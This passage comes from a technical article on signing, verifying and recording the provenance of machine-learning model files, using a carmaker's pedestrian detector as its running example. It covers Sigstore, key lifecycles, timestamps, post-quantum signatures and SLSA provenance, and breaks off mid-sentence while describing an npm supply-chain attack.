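A signature over the full package should stop the re-upload, since the changed wrapper no longer matches the original publisher's manifest, but only if the user requires the original publisher's signature. The dishonest developer can sign his own package, including the wrapper, and that signature will be valid. Arif and colleagues assessed Sigstore signing among other defences, and they propose an additional one, a small program that verifies the wrapper and records behaviour while the model runs.

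The detector has the same weakness, even though it has no prompt. An attacker can make the car ignore most of the pedestrians the network finds by raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, without changing any weights. Swapping the red and blue channels in the preprocessing settings would also damage detection. A reasonable rule is to sign every file that can change the output for a given camera image, including the code that processes the network's raw detections.

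A model signature covers only stored files. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that Sigstore does not cover a model's outputs or the origin of its training data.

### Three levels of maturity

Apart from the choice of files, a signature can vary in how much it claims about them. CoSAI sorts signing practice into three levels:

| Level | CoSAI's name | What it would mean for the detector |
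| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic artifact integrity | The release team's signature covers the exact files |
| 2 | Signature chaining and lineage | Signatures also link the 50 MB model to the checkpoint and the dataset behind it |
| 3 | Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | Signed records describe training and test results, and software rejects a model whose records break the carmaker's rules |

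A plain OMS signature reaches level 1. It ties a set of files to a signer but does not record where the files came from. Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section of the format for annotations, which will be supported later, and plans to record training data sources and the hardware used. Until then, the links for level 2 have to come from elsewhere, such as provenance records in the SLSA format.

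CoSAI expects companies at different levels to work together for some time. If the carmaker builds its detector on a pretrained network from a level 1 supplier, the chain ends at the supplier's signature, however detailed the carmaker's own records are.

### Who signs models today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta trained. The signature is evidence that NVIDIA published those files, but it is not a statement by Meta.

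NVIDIA signs just before publication, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes hashing a model once it is ready for deployment. Both approaches sign later than CoSAI advises. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes building signing into the training software, so that the ordinary command for saving a model also signs it.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried signing models at upload. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site automatically signs each uploaded model with the uploader's identity. This makes it harder to pose as a well-known company. But an intruder who takes over the company's account would also get a valid signature, and the signature does not show who trained the model. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment and does not report how many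 models were signed.

In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote that nothing on the public hubs Kaggle and Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its training was meant to produce.

### Whether servers check at download

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers). In the usual set-up, KServe downloads the model from a storage service or hub each time it starts a new copy, and doesn't compare the files with any digest or signature. If an attacker has replaced the model in storage, the server runs the replacement. Arif and colleagues, by contrast, write that model weights are "routinely verified".

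Kubernetes distributes ordinary programs as container images. If a model is packaged the same way, its digest can appear in the configuration that Kubernetes reads before it starts anything, so existing tools can check it. These checks don't cover models stored as loose files, because the download begins only after the checks have finished.

Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download program check the model against either a fixed digest or an OMS signature. In "enforce" mode, the model does not start if anything goes wrong, including if the signature is missing, because an attacker with access to storage could otherwise delete it. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway, which Kliukovkin says is useful during a transition but gives no protection. The proposal was still under review when he wrote. Red Hat already ships a separate tool that verifies OMS signatures on Kubernetes, but only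 for programs that the operator has marked for it.

A server that checks signatures can still be given the wrong model. Suppose the carmaker withdraws release 7 because it fails to detect children, and an attacker puts it back in storage. Its signature is still valid, and so is the signature on any other model from the same team. Kliukovkin's proposal therefore also checks the model's name and, where there is one, its version. The proposal does not yet fully specify how recent a model must be.

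The download program verifies the files only once, so another program that shares the storage could change them afterwards. If only the model server restarts, it rereads the stored files without a new check.

### What checking costs

Kliukovkin measured the cost of hashing on a rented server with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. The test files were mostly random data, which is a fair substitute because weights barely compress either. These are median times in seconds:

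| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download only | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Download, hashing the data as it arrives | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Download, then hash the stored files | 203.6 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time, because the processor can hash faster than the data arrives. Hashing afterwards adds 53% to the time for the 140 GB model. Nearly all of those extra 1,186 seconds go to rereading the files from disk, since the rate is about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit of 131 MB per second. The 14 GB model fits in memory, and hashing it afterwards adds only 7%. These times exclude checking the signature itself, which takes no longer for a larger model but may require a connection to Sigstore's servers.

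Two papers from October 2025 describe moving the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model, which can catch changes made after the file left the disk. Gan and Ghodsi report that their best method was 11 to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor, and that creating the signature took about 9 milliseconds. For an 8.6 GB model, the method needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory, whereas a simpler method that first copied the weights together needed another 8.6 GB.

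The figure of 269 is for the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the gain on the same card was at most 30. Some of the gain comes from hashing small blocks in parallel, as with a Merkle tree, which an ordinary processor with many cores could also do. The GPU digest covers only the weights, so the detector's labels and thresholds would need a separate check.

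Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, claim that a GPU can cut the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Part of their argument is that the connection from main memory to the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so 100 GB would take about three seconds to cross it. The claim is plausible for a model already in memory. But a disk like Kliukovkin's would need over 12 minutes to read 100 GB, and an ordinary processor could hash the data in that time without adding delay.

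The detector is too small for hashing time to matter. An ordinary processor would hash the detector's 50 MB in a fifth of a second at the earlier estimate of 250 MB per second. A vehicle computer ten times slower would take two seconds.

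## Who signed: identities and keys over a product's life

Suppose an accident investigator examines a crashed car in 2041. Its detector has a valid signature dated 2031, and she wants to know three separate things:

- Which key made the signature? She needs only the public key and some arithmetic.
- Who controlled that key in 2031? Probably the release team did, but a thief may have copied the key the year before.
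- Had the carmaker authorised that party to release this detector? A researcher could use a genuine company certificate to sign an experimental model that nobody had approved for customers' cars.

Checking a signature shows only which key made it. To find out who controlled the key and what they were allowed to sign, a verifier needs records that last longer than most certificates, and possibly longer than the companies that issued them.

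### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

A team that signs with an ordinary key has to keep the private half secret for years. Sigstore avoids this by making a new key for each signature and then throwing it away. Signers prove who they are by logging in through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. If the carmaker's automated release workflow signed the detector this way, it would take these steps:

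1. The workflow generates a key pair in memory.
2. It logs in to an identity provider such as GitHub and receives a token, a short signed statement of which account or workflow has logged in.
3. It sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the identity in the token with the new private key, which proves that it holds that key.
4. Fulcio checks the token and the proof, records a certificate for this key and identity in a public log, and returns the certificate.
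5. The workflow signs the manifest and obtains a signed timestamp for the signature. It then sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, and receives a proof that the log contains them.
6. It deletes the private key and saves everything else in the bundle beside the model.

Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* sets out the certificate steps in more detail, and Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes.

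A verifier may check the bundle years later. She specifies the identity and login provider she expects, and her software confirms that the certificate leads back to Sigstore's root and matches that identity. It then checks the signature and the log's proof, and confirms that the timestamp falls within the certificate's 10-minute validity period. The certificate will have expired by then, but it only needs to have been valid at the moment of signing. The software can do all of this offline if it already has Sigstore's public keys, a feature mentioned in Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. Five keyholders from different companies and universities look after the root of trust for those keys.

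The scheme depends on the timestamp, and Sigstore's own documents conflict on whether older timestamps can be trusted. Sigstore's *Security model*, last updated in 2022, claims that nobody can tamper with Rekor's timestamps later. But according to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the first version of Rekor takes the time from its own clock and leaves it out of the protected part of the log, so someone could change it without detection. With Rekor v2, signers get the time from a separate authority. The signing tool in NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* uses a v2 log only if such an authority is available.

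### Company certificates and bare keys

The OMS library also accepts a key without a certificate, or a certificate from a company's own hierarchy. In such a hierarchy, staff keep the root key offline and use it to certify each department's key.

| | Bare key | Company hierarchy | Sigstore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the verifier stores | The signer's public key | The company's root certificate | Sigstore's root keys and the expected identity |
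| What links the key to a signer | A private agreement or list | A certificate from the company | A login with an outside provider |
| What a thief needs | The private key | A department's key or, worse, the root key | Access to the login |
| Response to a theft | Replace the key on every verifier | Revoke one certificate | Recover the login and reject the thief's entries |
| Public record of signatures | None | None, unless the company keeps one | Rekor |

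Sigstore recommends its own method as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. That is reasonable for a model downloaded by strangers, who have had no earlier chance to get a key from the publisher. The carmaker builds both the signing system and the car that checks the signature, so a company key hierarchy suits it better. It can then sign releases without depending on an outside login provider for 20 years or disclosing every release in a public log.

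A company certificate can also specify what its holder may sign. If the release team's certificate covers "pedestrian detectors, customer vehicles" and the researcher's covers "test vehicles only", a customer's car can reject the experimental model on its own. With Sigstore, the verifier has to keep such rules in a separate policy. A carmaker that wants Sigstore's short-lived keys can run its own copy of Fulcio for internal work.

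### Who watches the log

Suppose an intruder takes over the release workflow's login and signs a detector that ignores cyclists. Verifiers reject signatures that have no entry in the public log, Rekor, so the intruder has to record the signature there. Rekor is an append-only Merkle tree, and outside parties called witnesses can check that nobody has altered or removed an entry. The release team can compare the entries under its identity with its own list of releases and find the signature it didn't make.

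Outsiders don't have that list. Fulcio does not monitor its own certificate log, and Sigstore concedes that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no third party watches. The log can help a company find out that a dishonest employee has issued a model in its name, but it can't stop the employee from doing so, although Sigstore presents it as a way to do that.

A program called rekor-monitor watches the log. The security company Trail of Bits prepared it for production use. The company's *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) lists a hosted alert service as a possible next step, so users then had to run the monitor themselves. The example in Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* checks once an hour. A car that installs updates within minutes could be running the malicious detector before anyone receives an alert. For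 updates that aren't urgent, the carmaker could have its cars wait a day after the timestamp to give the release team time to object.

### Evidence that outlasts its certificates

A car may be on the road for 15 to 20 years and an aircraft for 30 or more. Traditionally, the signer keeps a signature valid that long by signing the file again before each certificate expires, so the signer must still exist and have the file. A trusted timestamp removes most of that work. Under RFC 3161, the internet standard for timestamps, the carmaker sends a timestamp authority only a digest of its signature, so the authority never sees the model. The authority adds the current time, signs the digest and time together, and returns the result.

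The timestamp shows that the signature existed by that date. If a thief copies the release key in 2034, the investigator can still rely on a signature with a timestamp from 2031. The thief can write any date in his own statement, but an honest authority will only give him the current time. The carmaker still needs to know roughly when the theft happened. If it discovers in June that a key was copied but can't tell when, it should distrust every signature made since the last date it is sure the key was safe.

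The authority's own certificate and algorithms age too. RFC 4998 describes an *evidence record*, which an archive keeps alive by renewing it in one of two ways:

- Before the authority's certificate expires or its signature algorithm weakens, the archive obtains a new timestamp over the old one. This takes seconds.
- Before the hash function weakens, the archive hashes the original data again with a stronger function, together with the old timestamps, and has the result timestamped. For the detector's training data, that means reading all 20 TB again. If the carmaker has deleted an image, only its old digest is left to hash.

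A verifier starts with the newest timestamp, which she can check with keys that are still trusted, and works backwards. Each older timestamp must have been sound when the next one covered it. An archive that misses a renewal can't repair the gap later, because it can't get a timestamp for a past date. Renewal takes little work, though, because RFC 4998 lets the archive put thousands of records in one hash tree and renew them with a single timestamp.

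If an aircraft maker certifies a design in 2027 and builds it until 2045, and the last aircraft flies for 30 years, the evidence has to last until 2075. Renewing it every eight years would take five or six renewals, and the people who carry out the last ones may not have been born when the aircraft was designed.

An archive shouldn't rely on Rekor still being available in 2041. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says the project will periodically replace the log and freeze the previous one, and tells users to store the log's proofs with their artifacts. It also promises a year's notice before the original Rekor is frozen. The archive should also keep the public keys Sigstore used at the time, since the proofs can't be verified without them.

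### Replacing and revoking keys in a car

The investigator can look up old records, but the car has to verify the model on its own, sometimes without a connection or a reliable clock. If cars rejected any model with an expired certificate, emergency braking would switch off across the fleet on a single day. The car should therefore ignore the expiry date for a detector it has already accepted, and apply stricter rules only to new updates.

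To replace a root key, its holders use it to sign the new public key, which the car accepts because it still trusts the old one. A car stored for six years may have missed two replacements. It then needs both in order, so the carmaker has to keep every signed replacement key for as long as such cars exist.

To *revoke* a key is to stop trusting it before its planned expiry. The carmaker sends out a signed and numbered list of revoked keys, and the car rejects any list with a lower number than its current one. An attacker who blocks the car's connection can still stop it from receiving a list that revokes a stolen key. Revoking the release key also invalidates genuine detectors signed with it, so the carmaker should first deliver the same detector with a new signature, and revoke the old key in each car only once that copy is installed.

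Some keys cannot be revoked. In 2023 a ransomware group broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published stolen files. The security company Binarly reported that these included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products, and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard, a check in the processor, verifies the first firmware a PC runs. The manufacturer burns a digest of its public key into the chipset at the factory, and no later update can change it, so the affected PCs will accept firmware signed with the leaked Boot Guard keys for as long as they are in use.

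This permanence is deliberate because it also stops an attacker from installing their own key. A carmaker can keep most of that protection and still switch keys later by burning in several at the factory, along with a way to disable each one.

### When Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates expired

In 2026, PC owners went through a planned key replacement on a scale that no carmaker has faced. Secure Boot is a check on the programs that a PC runs before its operating system starts. The PC's firmware has a list of trusted certificates and a list of revoked ones, and a further key signs changes to both lists. Microsoft had issued its original certificates in 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives three expiry dates in 2026:

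- 24 June, for the key that signs changes to the two lists;
- 27 June, for the certificate that covers other companies' boot programs;
- 19 October, for the certificate that covers Windows' own boot loader.

PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates still start and receive ordinary updates, but they can't receive new protections for the start-up process, including new revocations, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*, a Czech news report, found that the June dates had passed without a mass outage, though Microsoft had not said how many PCs lacked the new certificates. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* gives a similar account of the October expiry.

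Installing the new certificates caused more visible trouble than letting the old ones expire. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) quotes an administrator with about 3,700 PCs. The settings for the change had failed on around 500 of them. Of the some 2,800 processed so far, about 30 had needed a disk-encryption recovery key at start-up. A Microsoft engineer replied that the certificate change shouldn't cause this and blamed unusual settings or firmware. This is one administrator's experience, but at the same rate of about 1%, 10,000 cars in a fleet of a million would need attention.

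The expiry also did not stop the use of old, insecure programs. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, by the security company ESET, describes 11 small boot programs that Microsoft had signed years earlier and that attackers could use to get around Secure Boot. An attacker could add one to any PC that trusted the 2011 certificate for other companies' programs. ESET reported them on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. Without the revocation, Secure Boot would still trust them because it ignores expiry dates, as Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI* (2026) points out.

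These programs read a signature's length from one place when they verified it and from another when they looked for revoked certificates. An attacker could make the two lengths differ so that a revoked certificate would pass. Revoking a signed program by its digest still worked, so a carmaker that withdraws a bad detector should list the detector's digest as well as any revoked certificate.

Microsoft faces an expiry with harsher effects in 2027. The certificates that PCs use to verify Windows Update servers run out on 17 May or 19 June, depending on the Windows version. According to Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026), PCs without replacement certificates will lose access to Windows Update, and their owners will have to install a fix some other way. A car in the same situation would have to go to a workshop.

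### A name that outlives its owner

The carmaker may buy its detector's pretrained network from a supplier, and that supplier may be sold, renamed or dissolved long before the last car is scrapped. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, showed what can happen to an abandoned name on Hugging Face. A model's name there consists of its author and a title.

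When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. In a fictional example, a company called DentalAI publishes a model, and Dentalligence later buys the company. DentalAI transfers the model to Dentalligence's account, and Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so customers' programs keep working. Then the administrators delete the empty DentalAI account. An attacker registers it and uploads a malicious model under the old name. The redirect stops, and every program that still requests the old name receives the attacker's model. Without the transfer, the programs would have failed for a while after the account was deleted, and someone might have noticed.

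Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered some of the deleted account names, uploaded models with hidden code, and gained access to the machines that ran them. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since they reported the problem in February 2025, but Saraf and Balassiano consider the general risk unsolved.

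They advise developers to request an exact version by its commit identifier or keep their own copy. If an attacker then takes over the name, the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model.

A signature helps only if the verifier expects a particular key or a lasting identity. If she accepts a signature from anyone who can log in as DentalAI, an attacker who gets into that account can sign too. Email addresses have the same weakness, because someone who buys a dissolved supplier's domain can receive its mail and may be able to log in as its release team. A verifier who relies on an email address should accept only signatures timestamped while the supplier owned the domain.

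A sale of the supplier is harder to spot when it signs with a key instead of a login. The buyer may get the supplier's private keys along with its servers, and every later signature will verify as before, though different people now control the key and the carmaker may have no contract with them. If the supplier is dissolved, its keys may be on a disk that a liquidator sells, with nobody left to revoke them. The simplest protection is for the carmaker to check each delivery when it arrives, sign it with its own key, and have the car accept only the carmaker's signatures. The supplier's signature then only has to be valid on the day of delivery, after which it is archived as evidence.

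### Signatures and quantum computers

Nearly all signatures today rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could use an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 to work out the private key from the public key. Nobody is known to have such a machine, and estimates of when one might exist vary widely. Quantum computers would affect hash functions much less, so the digests and Merkle trees that identify the detector and its data should remain secure.

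For signatures, the danger depends on how long verifiers keep accepting the key. If they have all dropped an old key before anyone can break it, forgeries made with it are useless. But a car built in 2027 with only an elliptic-curve root in permanent memory will still accept signatures that chain to that root in 2047. Archived evidence is also at risk, because a forger could recover a release key from 2031 and sign a detector that never existed. A timestamp protects the real detector if the archive has renewed that timestamp with a quantum-resistant signature in time.

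NIST has approved several replacements, shown here with an elliptic-curve signature for comparison:

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECDSA P-256, common today | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 |
| LMS, up to 1,024 signatures | 56 | 1,452 |
| XMSS, up to 1,024 signatures | 68 | 2,500 |

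ML-DSA is the general-purpose choice and relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA depend only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for longer. LMS and XMSS put many one-time keys under a Merkle tree, whose root is the public key. Each signature uses up one of those keys and includes the path to the root. If the signer uses the same one-time key for two different messages, an attacker may be able to forge a signature on a third. Restoring an old backup could cause this reuse, so NIST requires the signing hardware never to export the private key. SLH-DSA doesn't require the signer to track which keys have been used, but its signatures are larger.

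Even 29,792 bytes is less than a thousandth of the 50 MB detector. The size matters more in a small brake controller, or where permanent memory has to hold the public key.

NIST approved LMS and XMSS in 2020 and published the ML-DSA and SLH-DSA standards in August 2024. Its draft transition plan of November 2024 would deprecate weaker RSA and elliptic-curve keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030 and disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve keys after 2035. The NSA's rules for US national security systems, called CNSA 2.0, are stricter. New equipment generally has to comply from 1 January 2027, and software and firmware signing should use only ML-DSA-87, LMS or XMSS by 2030. The NSA does not accept SLH-DSA for this purpose. These rules don't bind a carmaker, but a company that also makes military aircraft will have to follow them.

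### A key plan for the detector

Suppose the carmaker releases the detector in 2027 and expects to support it for 20 years. It creates three LMS root keys, each in a hardware module at a different site, and the factory writes all three public keys into the car. The car accepts a new root key, release certificate or revocation list only if it carries signatures from two of the three root keys. A thief with one root key therefore can't get the car to accept any of these, and a carmaker that loses one can still sign with the other two. Each root key can sign 1,024 times, which is more than enough for a few signatures a year. The release team signs detectors with ML-DSA-87 and changes its key every two years.

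| Year | Event | What the carmaker does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (2027) | First release | Signs the manifest, gets a timestamp, and archives the bundle with the test report |
| 2, 4, 6 and so on | The release key reaches its planned end | Has two roots certify a new key, then destroys the old private key |
| 5 | Another company buys the network's supplier | Accepts nothing more under the supplier's key until the buyer has signed a contract and supplied a new key |
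| 7 (2034) | Someone steals the current release key | Signs the affected detectors with a new key, delivers them, then revokes the stolen key |
| 8 (2035) | The timestamp authority's certificate has two years left | Renews all the timestamps with a quantum-resistant authority |
| 12 | One root's hardware module wears out | Has the other two roots certify a replacement, since the old key can't leave its module |
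| 14 (2041) | The investigator asks about a signature from 2031 | Gives her the bundle, the renewed timestamps, and the record of who could use the key that year |
| 15 | A car returns after five years in storage | Sends it the root change from year 12, then the current revocation list and detector |
| 16 | The timestamps need renewing again | Renews them, and hashes the 20 TB again if SHA-256 looks weak |
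| 20 (2047) | Planned support ends | Transfers at least two roots and the archive to whoever will sign any later safety fix |

The plan still ends too early for some owners. If the factory builds the car for six years, the last one won't turn 20 until year 26.

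## Provenance: signed records of how a model was made

The accident investigator can now establish that the release team signed the detector in 2031. She may also want to know which images and code the carmaker's engineers used, which pretrained network they started from, and which computers trained the detector. These details make up the model's *provenance*, the record of which process, inputs and builder produced an artifact. If the training system signs this record as soon as training finishes, nobody can rewrite it undetected after the accident.

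The formats for signed provenance records come from ordinary software, where a build server compiles source code into a program. Training turns data into a model in a loosely similar way, so most proposals for machine learning reuse these formats.

### In-toto: checking a chain of steps

In-toto, whose statement format OMS uses for model signatures, began as a way to check a whole production process. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes its two main parts. The *layout*, signed by the project's owner, lists the expected steps and who may perform each one. Each step produces a *link*, a small record that contains the digests of the files that went into the step and of those that came out. A verifier compares each link with the layout.

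A layout for the detector could require five steps:

1. The labelling team delivers the images with their labels.
2. The training cluster produces the 200 MB checkpoint.
3. A conversion server turns the checkpoint into the 50 MB model.
4. The test laboratory tests the 50 MB model.
5. The release team signs it.

The verifier checks that the right party signed each link and that the digests match from one step to the next. If an insider edits the checkpoint between training and conversion, the digest going into step 3 no longer matches the one that came out of step 2. If someone skips the tests, the other four links are still valid, but the verifier detects that the fifth link required by the layout is missing. These checks don't detect an insider who controls the training cluster and changes the weights during step 2, because the link will contain the digest of the changed checkpoint.

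### What the SLSA levels require

How far to trust a link depends on the machine that produced it. SLSA (pronounced "salsa", short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades those machines. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Build level | Requirement | What it guards against | For the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes | The training script writes down the code and data it used |
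| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | The training cluster signs the record, not the engineer |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets away from them | Tampering during the build | One training job can't alter another or reach the cluster's key |

A Level 1 record is trivial to forge, but it would show if an engineer had accidentally trained a model with last month's settings. At Level 2, a forger has to attack the platform, which may still be easy. According to SLSA, Level 3 is meant for most software releases, but existing platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

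Training clusters would need changes to meet Level 3. Decoding 40 million JPEG files for every run wastes time, so a cluster may keep the decoded images on a shared disk. Level 3 forbids this if any job can write to that disk, because a researcher's experiment could alter the images that the release job reads a week later.

The Build levels take the source code as given. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track with four levels, which grade how the code was produced. Level 1 requires a version-control system. Level 2 adds a permanent history, with signed evidence of who made each change and when. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organisation's own rules, such as tests before every change, and Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to each change. An older version of SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4, and McCann still describes its Level 4.

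A carmaker could apply the Source Track to its training code without much trouble, but applying Level 4 to the labels would take a lot of work. If the labeller counts as one trusted person and a second spends five seconds checking each of 40 million images, the second check takes about 56,000 hours, or 31 years of one person's work. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a trusted robot from review, such as one that imports files in bulk, but an exempt import script would let in the contractor's mislabelled batch. The levels also don't cover anything from before the organisation adopted them, which would exclude years of existing recordings.

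### A provenance record for the detector

SLSA also defines a format for build provenance. Its fields translate to training fairly directly:

| Field | Compiling a program | Training the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builder | The build platform and everyone trusted to run it | The training cluster and its administrators |
| External parameters | The repository and branch that the developer selects | The repository, branch and configuration file that the engineer selects |
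| Internal parameters | Settings that the platform chooses | The number and type of graphics processors |
| Resolved dependencies | Source commit, compiler and libraries | Code commit, dataset, pretrained network and libraries |
| Subject | The program's digest | The checkpoint's digest |
| By-products | Build logs | Training log and the order of the examples |

A record for the detector's checkpoint might look like this, again with simplified fields and invented, shortened digests:

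```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "detector.ckpt", "digest": { "sha256": "b81e...44c9" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "carmaker training job, version 3",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "detector-training",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "config": "release.yaml"
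      },
      "internalParameters": { "processors": "64" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "training code",      "digest": { "gitCommit": "7d03...e15a" } },
        { "name": "pedestrians v7",     "digest": { "merkleRoot": "e6a4...0b72" } },
        { "name": "pretrained network", "digest": { "sha256": "33f9...c8d1" } },
        { "name": "libraries",          "digest": { "sha256": "5a10...97be" } }
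      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "training cluster, release mode" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run 4417",
        "startedOn": "2027-02-03T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2027-02-09T17:20:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "example order", "digest": { "sha256": "d27c...6f03" } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The random seeds and other training settings are in release.yaml. SLSA recommends this because verifying the code commit then also verifies the settings. A second record would cover the conversion, with the checkpoint's digest among its dependencies and the 50 MB model as its subject.

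The verifier must compare the record's external parameters with the values expected for a release, because an engineer chose them. SLSA considers the internal parameters trustworthy if the platform is, since the platform set them. The verifier should also accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, so that a signature made with the research cluster's key isn't accepted for a job on the release cluster.

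The list of dependencies may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort to record them, even at Level 3. If the training script downloads an extra batch of images halfway through, the record can omit them and still meet the standard. The carmaker could prevent this by cutting the training job off from the network and letting it read only the artifacts on the list.

### Where training differs from compiling

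A compiler usually finishes in minutes without intervention. The invented training run lasts six days, during which a processor may fail, or an engineer may see the error rising and reduce the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. At Level 3, the record must list every external parameter, and people outside the platform must have no other way to influence the build, so an undeclared adjustment breaks the rule. The carmaker can save the weights, end the run, and start a new job with the changed setting. Each job then has its own record, and the second record lists the first job's weights as a dependency. This method works well for a few interventions but badly for dozens.

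Labelling has no builder in SLSA's sense, because the labels depend on human judgement, such as a contractor's employee deciding whether the shape behind a bus is a pedestrian. A signed link can establish that the contractor delivered a certain label file on a certain day, and perhaps which employee drew each box, but no platform can attest that the employee judged the image correctly.

Models also tend to have more complicated origins than the one in the example. The supplier trained the pretrained network on its own data, another model may have suggested the labels, and engineers sometimes average the weights of several models into one. A model's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of the inputs it was built from. A detector that the carmaker trained on a Level 3 platform is at Build Level 3 even if its pretrained network came with no provenance. The SLSA project defends this rule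 as practical, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until every earlier supplier had. But much of a detector's behaviour may come from its pretrained network, so the carmaker should check the provenance of each input separately.

The most important difference between training a model and building software is that engineers often can't reproduce a training run exactly. With many programs, an independent party can compile the same source on a clean machine and compare digests to detect tampering. Training adds up billions of rounded numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add in a different order each time, so two untampered runs with the same data and seeds can produce different weights and unrelated digests. Engineers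 can force a fixed order on identical hardware and software, but this usually slows training, and an outsider would still need six days on the same cluster to repeat the run. This section doesn't cover ways to check the recorded training without repeating it exactly.

The conversion to 8 bits is much closer to compiling. It takes minutes, and if the converter always rounds the same way, a second team can repeat the conversion and compare digests. Independent rebuilding is therefore realistic for this last step, where a compromised converter could change chosen weights.

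### Proposals for machine learning

In 2023, Google engineers proposed using Sigstore signatures and SLSA provenance for models. They demonstrated provenance by training small image classifiers on GitHub's build machines, where existing tools worked. The signing part of the project grew into the OMS library. Provenance needs training clusters that can generate and sign provenance records themselves, which a team can't add by installing a library.

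Atlas, a framework that Spoczynski and Melara published in 2025 with their Intel colleague Sebastian Szyller, covers the pipeline from data preparation onwards. It gives each artifact a signed record linked to the records of its inputs, in a format that the C2PA coalition designed for tracing photographs and videos. It also uses a transparency log and hardware attestation of the software that performs a step. This would reduce the carmaker's need to trust the cluster's administrators, but the carmaker would have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

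An IETF draft also covers attestations over an AI model's lifecycle. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed, so a supplier who claims to follow this one is following a proposal rather than a standard.

A less ambitious record is the AI *bill of materials*, which lists a model's components, such as its datasets, parent models and libraries, often with licences and known limitations. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main bill-of-materials formats, added support for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024, and CISA and its G7 partners issued guidance on AI bills of materials in 2026. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own requirements to the hygiene rules that make the label credible. The carmaker's staff could compile a bill by hand years after training and sign it without any evidence that it is complete. A bill is still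 useful if the supplier of the pretrained network announces a backdoor, because the carmaker can search its bills for that network's digest and find the affected models.

### Valid provenance for malicious packages

An attack on ordinary software on 11 May 2026 showed that malicious packages can carry valid provenance records. The target was TanStack, an open-source project that publishes JavaScript libraries on npm, the main registry for such packages. According to NVD's *CVE 2026 45321*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. All 84 had valid provenance. The malware stole credentials from developers' machines and used them to spread. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript client of Mistral AI, which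 develops language models, and 19 packages for aviation data.

The attackers didn't need to steal a password or a long-lived key. The SLSA project describes three stages, given here in outline:

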